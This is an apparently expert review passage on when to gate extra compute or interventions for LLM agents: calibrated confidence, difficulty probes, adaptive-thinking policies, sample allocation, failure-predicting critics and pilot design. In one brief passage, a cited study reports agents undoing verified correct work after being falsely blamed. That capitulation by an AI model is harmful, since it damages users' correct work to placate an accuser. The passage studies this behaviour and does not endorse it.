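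The simplest signal is the agent's stated confidence. Small models often report this poorly without training. Hathidara found that the agent's single most probable response at the first step gave a confidence of exactly 50% on all 64 household tasks tested. Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

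The step number alone is a strong baseline for predicting success, because successful attempts finish early and most late steps belong to failed ones. Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in about 20% of household attempts, but only 5.7% of all steps came from those successes, which implies that failed attempts ran about four times as long. A score that just fell with time would therefore get a good AUROC over all steps without measuring how a particular attempt was going.

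### Training an agent to predict its own failure

In Hathidara's live training, the agent makes six attempts at each task, and the label for every step is the final result of its attempt, Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent earns this reward for stating confidence c that the attempt will succeed:

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the average reward for stating confidence c is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. With a true chance of 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns 0.43. The agent also earns reward for succeeding, so training could have changed how it acts, but its success rate on the household tasks stayed near 20%.

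The agent usually fails, and much of the large drop in calibration error came from it learning to report lower confidence overall. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward. A constant forecast could have improved calibration in the same way. The ranking improved less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

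A score can rank steps well because it is higher on easy tasks or because it is higher on attempts that are going well. Hathidara separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In this comparison, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version met Hathidara's preset criterion. The agent had learned to identify sooner which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Results were more encouraging in the text adventures, where there was a gain of 0.07 over the first three steps, although it faded over the full attempt.

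Knowing which tasks will fail is useful for a gate that decides at the start whether to hand over a task. A gate that decides when to retry a step has to detect that the current attempt has gone wrong, and the training helped much less with that. The label doesn't record what a handoff or a retry would have achieved.

### Difficulty probes on hidden states

A *difficulty estimator* predicts how hard a task is for an agent, often from the model's internal activations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to estimate one quantity from those activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) applied linear probes to a model's activations after it had processed a problem and before it generated any text. They trained some probes to predict the share of sampled answers that were right, and others to predict success under one fixed procedure, such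 as a majority vote among five answers.

"Difficulty" has at least two meanings, and the probes predicted difficulty for humans better than difficulty for the model. On competition problems for school students, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 when the target was how hard the students found each problem, but only 0.40 to 0.64 when it was the model's own success rate. A probe trained on human difficulty labels will accurately predict how hard a problem is for people, but the developer needs to know how likely the model is to solve it.

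How difficult a problem is for a model also depends on how much the model reasons. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The AUROC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64, although a nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at high effort. Each probe's labels come from a single effort setting, so no single probe can estimate how much more effort would improve accuracy. A developer could subtract the low-effort prediction from the high-effort one, but errors in both would make the gain hard to estimate, since it averages only 5.4 percentage points.

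Comparing forecasts works better when the choices differ more. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among several models, and matched the accuracy of the best single model on the MATH benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. The probes forecast success separately for each model, so these forecasts do take the intervention, here the choice of model, into account.

The confusion between hard tasks and failing attempts also affects probes that read the model partway through its work. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that most positive results for such probes were obtained without controlling for problem difficulty. It cites one study in which the gap between successful and failed attempts at the same problem fell as low as 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 if scores are normally distributed.

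*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cuts each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns, keeps all runs of a task on the same side of the split between training and testing, and compares the probe with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. These precautions stop a probe from succeeding by memorising tasks or counting steps. It could still succeed by recognising that a new task looks hard, so a developer who wants to use the probe to trigger retries also needs to compare attempts at the same task.

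### Policies that learn when to think

Some developers skip the estimate and use reinforcement learning to train the model to choose. Suppose a model reasons before answering with probability π, and let Q_think and Q_direct be the expected reward minus cost of reasoning and of answering directly. The expected return is

J = π Q_think + (1 − π) Q_direct

and its rate of change with π is Q_think − Q_direct, which is the net benefit of reasoning. Training that increases J therefore makes reasoning more likely where the benefit is positive and less likely where it is negative. It would be unfair to describe such a policy as a confidence gate, since it is optimised for exactly the quantity a gate needs. Its drawback is that it reports a choice and not an estimated gain. A model that reasons with 90% probability need not expect to gain more than one that reasons with 60% probability, so a developer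 whose costs change may have to train it again.

*When Should a Robot Think?* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, subtracting a weighted penalty for reasoning from the task reward. Its model of the environment separates difficulty from benefit. Thinking multiplies the probability of failure by 1 − α(s), where α(s) is the "reasoning gain" in state s. With a reasoning gain of 0.1, an 80% chance of failure falls by 8 points to 72%, while with a gain of 0.5, a 40% chance falls by 20 points to 20%. The model assumes that α(s) is never negative, which excludes cases where thinking makes failure more likely. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which a thinking step is worth choosing where it improves the action that follows.

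Papers often use the word "difficulty" for these policies even when the policies respond to benefit. *AdaptThink* (2025) describes its model as choosing a thinking mode by problem difficulty, and finds that answering directly can be faster and more accurate on relatively simple tasks. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term "difficulty proxy" for the difference between a model's success rates with and without reasoning, which is the benefit of reasoning before subtracting its cost.

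Kim and colleagues train only the model's choice of the first token after the marker that opens its reasoning. That token determines whether the model reasons or answers at once. For each problem, they sample the same number of answers in each mode, so the training data contain the outcomes of both. Their method uses about 2% of the training compute of earlier methods.

However, their update does not exactly track the benefit of reasoning, because it measures how many standard deviations each mode's success rate is from that mode's batch average. Suppose direct answers succeed 20% of the time on average and reasoned answers 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each mode. On one problem, direct answers succeed 50% of the time and reasoned answers 80%. Direct answering is then 1.5 standard deviations above its average, while reasoning is at its average. If the two modes start out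 equally likely, the update favours answering directly, although reasoning is 30 points better. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the small bonus that Kim and colleagues give direct answers to save compute. The model learns which problems are relatively well suited to direct answers, but the developer still has to choose how many to answer directly.

An earlier stage of their work shows how much that choice matters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that always reasoned got 83.6% of 500 competition maths problems right. Accuracy was 83.8% with a threshold that sent 62 of the problems to direct answers, but 82.2% with a slightly lower threshold that sent 155. Even at the lower threshold, about 90% of the direct answers were right, which could reassure a developer who looked only at those problems. Overall accuracy is the better measure because it also reflects how the model would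 have done on those problems by reasoning.

### Why difficulty is not benefit

Repeated sampling makes the difference between difficulty and benefit easy to calculate. Suppose a model can try a problem several times, each try succeeds independently with probability g, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. One more try helps only if the first k fail and the new one succeeds, so it adds

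g(1 − g)ᵏ

| Chance of success per try | Gain from a second try | Gain from a tenth try |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 points | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 3.9 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 0.1 points |
| 95% | 4.75 points | Almost none |

A second try adds as much to the chance of solving a very hard problem, where each try succeeds with probability g = 5%, as it does for a very easy one, where g = 95%. After k tries, one more adds the most when g is 1/(k + 1), so the problems that benefit most from another try are harder when more tries have already been made. If a second try must raise the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, g has to be between about 11% and 89%. A rule that retries whenever confidence is below a single threshold would therefore waste tries on problems the model has almost no chance of solving.

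These figures apply when the developer commits to a number of tries in advance. If the checker reports each failure before the next try, a further try is worth g. Retries should then go to the failed problems with the highest chance of success, rather than to those with the lowest confidence.

So far g is known exactly, and the gain follows from it. A calibrated score c guarantees only that g averages c among the problems with that score. Their average gain from a second try is

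E[g(1 − g) | c] = c(1 − c) − Var(g | c)

where Var(g | c) is the variance of g among those problems. If every problem scored 50% has g = 0.5, the variance is zero and a second try adds 25 points. If half of them have g = 0 and half have g = 1, the variance is 0.25 and a second try adds nothing. The score is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Substituting c for g in the formula gives the most that a second try could add on average, and overstates the gain whenever the score merges problems with different success rates.

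### Predicting the gain itself

*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how much each additional sample will improve the result, and gives the next sample to the problem with the largest predicted gain. For chat, where answers get a graded score, the model learns to predict these gains directly from measured results. For maths and code, where an answer is either right or wrong, it predicts the chance that a single sample is correct, and the gain from further samples is calculated from that. The maths and code experiments assume a reliable checker, using known answers for maths and unit tests for code.

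| Task | Compute saved for the same quality | Where the method helped |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25–50% | At an average of 8 or more samples per problem |
| Code | Up to 50% | Mainly below 8 samples, with mixed results above |
| Chat, all queries | 0–10% | At the small budgets tested |
| Chat, queries with very high or very low variation in quality | 25–40% | At the small budgets tested |

The results for code show how a small error in g can make the formula misallocate samples. The model had no chance of solving about half of the coding problems, compared with 5% of the maths problems. If the predictor gives a hopeless problem a 1% chance, the formula still estimates that another try after 50 failures will add 0.6 percentage points, far more than it estimates for a problem with g = 0.5. At large budgets, the method gave so many samples to hopeless problems that it did worse than giving every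 problem the same number. A variant that grouped problems with similar predictions and gave each group one budget avoided this and beat the uniform allocation throughout.

Damani and colleagues also predicted how likely a stronger procedure's answer was to beat a weaker one's. In one test, using these predictions to choose between the two procedures cut calls to a compute-intensive search method by 25–40% at similar quality. At some budgets, this did better than always using the stronger procedure, because the weaker one sometimes gave the better answer.

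A difficulty predictor can be useful once a developer converts its output into an estimate of the gain from further action. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused a predictor they had built for choosing training problems. They gave fewer samples to problems that were easy or looked unsolvable, and more to hard problems that looked solvable. This saved up to 36.4% of the compute with no loss of accuracy, although the predictions were weaker on tasks unlike those in training.

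Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, add the cost of finishing an answer to the forecast. Their method, ZIP-RC, uses spare entries in the model's vocabulary to output a joint forecast of an answer's final quality score and remaining length as the model writes it. The forecasts need no extra pass through the model. The system then compares sets of partial answers by

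E[best score] − β(α × expected total length + (1 − α) × expected longest length)

The total length represents compute, the longest length represents waiting time, and α and β set how much each counts. The joint forecast matters because an unpromising answer may be worth finishing if it is nearly done, and a more promising one may take too long.

Manvi and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that used the same forecasts but dropped any answer whose predicted score fell below 0.4. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, for similar amounts of computation.

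| Model | Majority vote | Drop answers with low predicted scores | Best expected score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.1% | 43.3% | 65.8% |
| LFM2-1.2B | 49.6% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| LFM2-350M | 26.9% | 21.7% | 38.8% |

Acting on predicted success alone did worse than a plain majority vote with two of the three models, while ZIP-RC, which weighs the expected gain against the resources needed, did best with all three. The comparison somewhat favours ZIP-RC, because the simpler rule had one fixed threshold and used less compute with those two models. On an easier set of school maths problems, the simpler rule was slightly ahead with LFM2-1.2B.

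ZIP-RC can also overstate the value of another sample. It calculates the expected best score as if the samples were independent draws from the forecast, but a 50% forecast may reflect doubt about whether the model can solve the problem at all. Manvi and colleagues saw a related failure in a less compute-intensive version that trained only the model's output layer. That version overestimated how much the quality of answers would vary and used too much compute on extra samples.

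### A difficulty signal that did not pay for itself

Even a signal whose statistical link to benefit is very well established can be nearly useless for decisions. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in 15 African languages. The study tested passing examples from a small classifier to a larger one that needs about eight times the computation. Across 9,000 examples, this corrected 24.7% of the answers, made 11.2% wrong and left 64.1% neither better nor worse, for a net gain of 13.5 percentage points.

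Ogunade measured benefit in two ways: the rise in the probability given to the right answer, and the change in whether the final answer was right. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.655, and different signals predicted them. *Effective rank*, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a model's internal representation of a sentence occupies, had a correlation of −0.127 with the rise in probability within each language. This is very unlikely to be chance given the number of examples, but effective rank had no reliable link to the change in correctness. The small classifier's confidence was unrelated to the rise in probability but had a correlation of −0.099 with the change in correctness.

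This distinction affected Ogunade's experiment. The first version trained a gate on the rise in probability but judged it by correctness, which made internal signals look clearly worse than confidence. Training the gate on correctness removed most of the difference. The results below cover the 11 languages where the small classifier did better than chance, when each gate could send 60% of examples to the larger one.

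| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always use the small classifier | 42.6% |
| Send a random 60% | 51.9% |
| Send 60% by internal signals | 53.5% |
| Send 60% by confidence | 54.3% |
| Send 60% by both | 54.5% |
| Always use the larger classifier | 57.7% |
| Choose with knowledge of the right answers | 68.8% |

No gate beat always using the larger classifier at any budget, and Ogunade concludes that adaptive routing is not worthwhile here. This holds if only accuracy matters. With a penalty of 15 points for each use of the larger classifier, always using it scores 42.7, never using it scores 42.6, and the gate that combines both signals scores 45.5. The signals then add about 3 points, but it is unclear which signal is best because the differences between them are smaller than the variation across languages.

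Ogunade also takes the 68.8% as evidence that a better gate could be learned. The figure shows how much there is to gain, but not that any signal available beforehand can predict the gain. Two classifiers guessing independently among three answers would each be right a third of the time, and someone who knew the answers could choose between them and be right 56% of the time. No gate could learn to capture any of that 22-point gain.

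## Piloting the intervention: how often it rescues and how often it spoils

An intervention can save a run that was going to fail, but it can also ruin one that was going to succeed. Before fitting a gate to any of these signals, a developer should get a rough estimate of how often each happens by running a pilot in which the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the intervention.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) shows how much harm an intervention can do when it isn't piloted first. The paper's critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its predictions lowered one agent's success rate by about 25 percentage points.

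### A critic that interrupts the agent

The critic is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads each step of a run and estimates the probability that the agent will fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from the benchmarks HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA, whose assistant tasks involve browsing and other tools. They labeled each step with the final result of its run.

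When the critic estimates a probability of failure above 60%, the system intervenes in one of two ways. A *rollback* undoes the agent's last action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. A *warning* lets the action stand and adds a message with a prediction of failure and a request to reconsider. The agent has 15 actions per task, and the critic may interrupt up to three times.

Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones. Agents using Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 attempted 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation that the critic had not seen in training. Results are averages over two or three runs.

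### The break-even failure rate

Let p be the agent's failure rate without the intervention. The *recovery rate* r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the *disruption rate* d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Rescued tasks then make up pr of the total and spoiled tasks make up (1 − p)d, so the success rate changes by

Δ = pr − (1 − p)d

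This is positive when p(r + d) is larger than d, which gives the break-even condition

p > d / (r + d)

If the rescue rate r equals the spoiling rate d, the intervention helps an agent that fails more than half the time. If d is much larger than r, it helps only an agent that fails nearly every time.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the Qwen agent's failure rate was p = 0.89. The intervention rescued failing runs at a rate of r = 0.12 and spoiled successful ones at a rate of d = 0.56. The failure rate is above the break-even rate of 0.56/0.68 = 0.82, so the intervention should help. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points, and Vasudev and colleagues observed 4.7 points in the pilot.

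That agreement is not evidence for the rule, because the rule follows from arithmetic. In any set of paired runs, p exceeds the break-even rate exactly when rescues outnumber disruptions. The pilot's figures are consistent with 150 runs, in which 16 of 134 failures were rescued and 9 of 16 successes were disrupted. That is a net gain of 7 runs, or 4.7 points. The formula gives 4.5 only because its inputs are rounded.

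The pilot's rates correctly predicted an improvement on new tasks but greatly overestimated its size. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94.2% of the time without intervention. With r and d from the pilot, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained only 1 to 2 points and the best version of the warning gained 2.8.

This is unsurprising because there were so few successes to spoil. Nine out of 16 is compatible with a true disruption rate between about a third and three quarters. If the runs were independent, an intervention with no average effect would still split 25 changed runs 16 to 9 or better about 11% of the time.

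### Results on the three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without intervention | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
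| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even the best version of the intervention lowered MiniMax's performance by 25.5 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. Those losses are far too large to be chance. The smaller GAIA losses may be, because with 30 tasks the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points.

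The only encouraging result, Qwen's 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld, is uncertain. Its p-value of 0.014 comes from a one-sided test of the best of four versions, and correcting for the four comparisons raises it to 0.056. Recalibrated warnings lowered GLM's success on ALFWorld from 14.7% to 13.4%, although Vasudev and colleagues write that no intervention degraded performance there.

The limit of 15 actions may also explain much of the high failure rate on ALFWorld. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a somewhat larger Qwen model 64 actions, and it completed 81% of a selected set of ALFWorld tasks when nothing interfered with its observations. A developer facing a 94% failure rate should probably try a longer limit before adding a critic.

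On HotPotQA and GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues found that every disruption occurred in a run where the agent would have succeeded by step 1. For example, the Qwen agent was asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners and immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", but after three interruptions it returned Chinese characters instead of the romanised word. In other runs the agent kept searching until it ran out of steps. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. So much of its collapse might have been avoided if the system had saved the answer the critic objected to and returned it when the steps ran out.

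### Calibration, thresholds and random interruptions

Recalibration cut the critic's calibration error by 44% for Qwen and 58% for GLM but did not reliably increase success. On HotPotQA, it changed Qwen's success by +1.4 points with rollback and −1.6 with warnings, and GLM's by −1.6 and −0.6, respectively. The experiment could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 5 points. GLM did better with recalibration on GAIA, but that result is again based on 30 tasks.

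This recalibration keeps the scores in the same order and the trigger stayed at 60%, so it only raised the threshold on the raw score, to about 72% for Qwen and 97% for GLM. Interruptions of GLM fell from 2.50 to 0.73 per task, but it still answered no more questions correctly. The critic needed almost no correction for MiniMax, where it did the most damage despite having the lowest calibration error of the three both before and after recalibration.

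Changing the threshold did not fix the method either. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for recalibrated rollback with Qwen on HotPotQA, where the success rate without intervention was 57%.

| Rule for interrupting | Success |
|---|---|
| Critic above 40% | 51% |
| Critic above 50% | 43% |
| Critic above 60% | 51% |
| Critic above 70% | 54% |
| Critic above 80% | 52% |
| Critic above 90% | 48% |
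| At random, as often as the critic | 49% |
| Only after step 5 | 53% |

None of these rules produced a visible gain. The jagged pattern looks like noise, and the 60% setting scored 54.7% in the main experiment but 51% here. The experiment can't resolve a difference of 2 points, or even 4, so it doesn't establish that 70% is the best threshold or that the critic is no better than random interruptions at the same rate.

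If every disruption began with a run that was right by step 1, waiting until after step 5 should have caused none. Waiting still scored 4 points below the baseline, though that gap may be chance. On ALFWorld, the same rule with rollback lowered Qwen's success from 5.8% to 4.3%, so it isn't a safe default.

### Is the critic's accuracy secondary?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that how well an agent absorbs a correction matters most and that the critic's accuracy is secondary. Their main evidence is that even if the critic interrupted only the runs that would otherwise fail, recalibrated rollback on HotPotQA would gain at most 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. They also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's.

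The ceiling shows that better prediction has limited upside with this intervention. But the disruption rate depends on the critic as well as the agent, and Vasudev and colleagues measured it under their critic. A critic that never interrupted a successful run would reduce the term (1 − p)d to zero, leaving a change of pr, which cannot be negative. MiniMax would then gain 4.0 points instead of losing 25.5. False alarms account for that 29.5-point gap, so it's hard to call the critic's accuracy secondary. The larger critics don't test whether better accuracy would help, since they predicted failure no better.

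The critic was also much less accurate on tasks the agent was going to complete than its AUROC of 0.94 suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, it interrupted the Qwen agent at least three times on 78 of them, although the agent would have succeeded on 58 of the 100 without interruption. Only 42 tasks were going to fail, so at least 36 of the interrupted tasks were going to succeed, a false alarm rate of at least 62% among successes. A critic can raise this many false alarms and still score well over all steps, because most steps come from long failed runs.

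Perfect failure prediction is much stronger than calibration, however, because it means knowing how each particular run will end.

Agents differ in how easily a false alarm leads them to damage correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) started 14 models from correct work and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest damage rate, at 12.5% of runs. MiniMax-M2.7, a later relative of the agent that did worst under the critic, had the highest, at 60.1%. The accusations came through channels such as messages and project files, so these rates don't transfer to a critic's warnings, but they support the view that the agent matters too.

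The form of the interruption also matters. In two of the models, Mao and colleagues cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2% by requiring the agent to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that replacing generic feedback with specific feedback cut false blocks more than threefold, to 2.9%, but only from 15.9% to 13.2% on unfamiliar tasks. More detail helped one model and hurt another when Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

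### Rescues and disruptions that happen by chance

Vasudev and colleagues also publish counts of rescued and spoiled episodes for HotPotQA and GAIA combined, but these counts do not fit their other results. They list 61 rescues and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, while their text reports 7.3 disruptions per rescue. The same counts imply a 74% failure rate for MiniMax, although it failed 36% of the time on HotPotQA and 53% on GAIA. For GLM they list 58 rescues and 13 disruptions, which would be a large gain, but GLM did not improve on either benchmark.

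The ceilings give more consistent results. Each ceiling is the gain with perfect failure prediction, which equals the number of rescued tasks. Subtracting the actual change in success from that number gives the number of spoiled tasks. For MiniMax, the result is 7.4 spoiled tasks per rescued task, close to the ratio in the text.

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the gain from running each task twice without intervention and always choosing the better run. This gain equals the share of tasks on which the first run fails and the second succeeds. About as many tasks should succeed first and then fail, so the gain also estimates how often a plain rerun would "spoil" a success.

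| Agent on HotPotQA, per 100 tasks | Rescued by rollback | Spoiled by rollback | Changed in each direction by a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 | 29.5 | 11.0 |

For Qwen and GLM, rollback spoiled no more tasks than a plain rerun would have, and it rescued fewer. Only MiniMax shows clear disruption. An appendix to the paper reports smaller gains from taking the better of two runs, 5.3 points for Qwen and 5.6 for GLM, and on those figures rollback did spoil more of Qwen's tasks than a rerun would have. On either set of figures, a large part of r and d can be ordinary variation between runs. This variation adds about equally to rescues and disruptions, so it cancels out of the net change, but it makes the separate rates unreliable for predicting what will happen at a different failure rate.

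A developer also needs an untreated control to judge whether an intervention helped an agent recover from a particular error. *Sentry* (2026) split 200 runs at the moment of intervention. With guidance, 60.5% of the agents got past the problem, compared with 33.5% without it, so more than half of the apparent recoveries would have happened anyway. *When to Intervene?* (2026) treats such self-recovery as something to predict before deciding to intervene.

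Xiao and colleagues removed most of the random variation by branching from identical states and having the model always choose its most likely output. Their intervention was a refresh, which requests the current observation from the environment. Across 106 tasks, it rescued 2 and spoiled 6 when the agent's information was correct, and rescued 17 and spoiled 10 when the information was two steps out of date. They also tested a kind of placebo, a refresh that hid the returned observation from the agent. Of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued in that test, the placebo rescued eight. Apparently, much of the benefit came from disturbing the run, and the new information added little.

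### How to run a pilot

The pilot should use tasks from the intended application, with the same model, tools, step limit and intervention that the developer plans to deploy. Each task needs at least two runs without the intervention, to measure ordinary variation, and at least one with it. If the environment allows branching and the model's choices are deterministic, one run with the intervention and one without it from the same state are enough.

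The developer mainly counts the tasks the intervention rescues and the tasks it spoils. The estimated gain is the number rescued minus the number spoiled, divided by the total number of tasks. The developer then subtracts the cost of the intervention. Recording the step of the first interruption and whether the run ended without an answer also helps show what to fix. Vasudev and colleagues recommend forbidding interruptions before step 2, and estimate that this recovers 2 to 3 points.

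If a share x of N tasks changes result in either direction, the 95% margin of error on the gain is roughly 1.96√(x/N). About 18% of Qwen's HotPotQA tasks changed under rollback. At that rate, the margin is 12 points with 50 tasks and 8 points with 100, and reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 800 tasks. The pilot of 50 to 100 tasks that Vasudev and colleagues suggest would therefore detect a collapse like MiniMax's but could not confirm a gain of 3 points.

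Small pilots work best when the options differ widely. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a small agent and a stronger model on 20 labelled tasks per benchmark, and switched the whole benchmark to the stronger model only if it scored higher in the pilot. This averaged 57.4 points at 36% lower cost than always using the stronger model, which averaged 53.5. The same kind of pilot gained nothing when used to decide whether to give the small agent error messages and retries.

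Jin and colleagues also tried using those retries only on runs that had failed without them. Spoiled tasks fell from 2.20 to 0.87 per 100, but success rose by only half a point. Token use rose by 68% because the agent had to complete an ordinary run first.

When the pilot shows no clear gain, the developer can put the extra effort into a second complete run and choose between the two results. Vasudev and colleagues recommend this whenever d is larger than r. That can't be the whole rule, because d was nearly five times r in their own ALFWorld pilot and the intervention still came out ahead. It is better to compare the two gains directly. If two runs disagree on a share x of tasks and the method of choosing is right on a fraction a of those, the gain over a single run is

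x(a − ½)

For Qwen on HotPotQA, x is about 22%. Always choosing the right run gains 11 points, choosing it three quarters of the time gains 5.5, and choosing at random gains nothing. In a small test, the critic chose poorly, picking the right run on only 2 of 8 disputed tasks for Qwen and 7 of 11 for GLM.

The agent's own confidence at the end of a run may do better. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested five models on long research tasks. Stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85 once the agent had finished, but no signal tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through. One reason for the gap is that agents often abandon a line of search and start another, so low confidence midway may concern a path the agent is about to leave. With two models on three benchmarks, restarting runs that ended in low confidence gave higher accuracy than interrupting runs midway, for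 a similar number of steps.

That advice suits research tasks, where an agent mostly reads and can start again without consequences. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions change the files that later ones depend on, three of the models had a halfway AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Interrupting can help more there, and a second run requires a fresh copy of the environment. If the agent's actions affect the outside world, such as sending an email or making a payment, a second run may not be possible.

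## Checking whether the signal points towards benefit or harm

A pilot estimates the average effect of an intervention, but a gate must also identify the states where the intervention helps. Most gates rely on the assumption that an agent gains more from extra work when it is uncertain. Li and colleagues tested this assumption in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (May 2026) and found that high uncertainty can accompany more benefit for one model and less for another, even on the same task. A developer should therefore check the direction of a signal before setting a threshold on it. The paper also makes stronger claims about harm and about what a single score can never do, but its appendices do not support them.

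### The correlation between entropy and benefit

The agents worked in six environments. They answered questions that needed facts from several documents (HotpotQA), checked claims against Wikipedia (FEVER), bought products in a simulated shop (WebShop), wrote programs (APPS), did household tasks in a text game (TWExpress) and crafted items in a game inspired by Minecraft (Plancraft).

The intervention was a set of rollouts. In four of the environments, the system tried each of five candidate actions in a copy of the environment and let the agent continue for two more steps. It did this five times per candidate, then executed the candidate with the highest average score. In APPS, it wrote three programs and submitted the first that passed the provided tests. In WebShop, it played out three complete shopping trips and kept the one with the highest reward.

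The table shows the rank correlation between token entropy and the benefit of rollouts. A positive figure means that rollouts tend to help more when entropy is high, which is the assumption behind most gates.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
| WebShop | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |
| FEVER | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
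| APPS | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |
| TWExpress | −0.290 | – | – |
| Plancraft | −0.016 | – | −0.176 |

Only WebShop has a positive correlation for all three models. On FEVER, a gate that fires at high entropy would work fairly well for Llama and badly for Phi. On APPS, it would work for Qwen but not for Llama. The dashes mark three cells that Li and colleagues print as zero. According to their appendix, these cells have no meaningful correlation because entropy took at most two values or rollouts never won.

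The FEVER results are the best evidence for a reversal. The correlations come from 824 states with Phi and 840 with Llama, but states from the same run share a claim and a history, so they aren't independent. Runs have a median of 8 steps. In the worst case, where each run carries only as much information as a single state, the 95% interval would be about −0.34 to +0.04 for Phi and +0.26 to +0.57 for Llama. The two models would still clearly differ, although Phi's correlation might not be negative.

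A difference in scale between the models' entropies cannot explain the reversal, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the states.

Some of the other figures are less certain because the reported values conflict. Li and colleagues give the HotpotQA correlation for Qwen as −0.327 in one table and −0.041 in another. They also report an AUROC of 0.50 for predicting benefit from entropy there. If benefit is a yes-or-no label and few states tie on entropy, a correlation of −0.327 would require an AUROC of 0.31 or lower, so those two results can't both come from the same data. For Phi on APPS, the correlation is −0.024 in the main table and −0.129 in an appendix, and for Llama on Plancraft it is −0.176 and −0.041.

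### Two kinds of state

Li and colleagues explain the reversals with a *two-source model*. In some states, the agent is uncertain because its context is incomplete or mistaken and cannot support an improvement. In others, it is uncertain because several actions could work, and rollouts can find the best of them. The average benefit is −αH in the first kind of state and +βH in the second, where H is entropy and α and β are positive.

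Let p be the share of states where the context cannot support an improvement. The overall relation between entropy and benefit then has a slope of roughly

β − (α + β)p

which changes sign when p reaches β/(α + β). With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, for example, the sign changes when a third of the states are unsuitable for rollouts. The slope is +0.08 if a fifth of them are unsuitable and −0.10 if half are.

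The share depends on the model as well as the task. A model that has some prior information about a claim may be choosing between two sensible searches, while a model that has none is guessing. This would explain the difference between Phi and Llama on FEVER.

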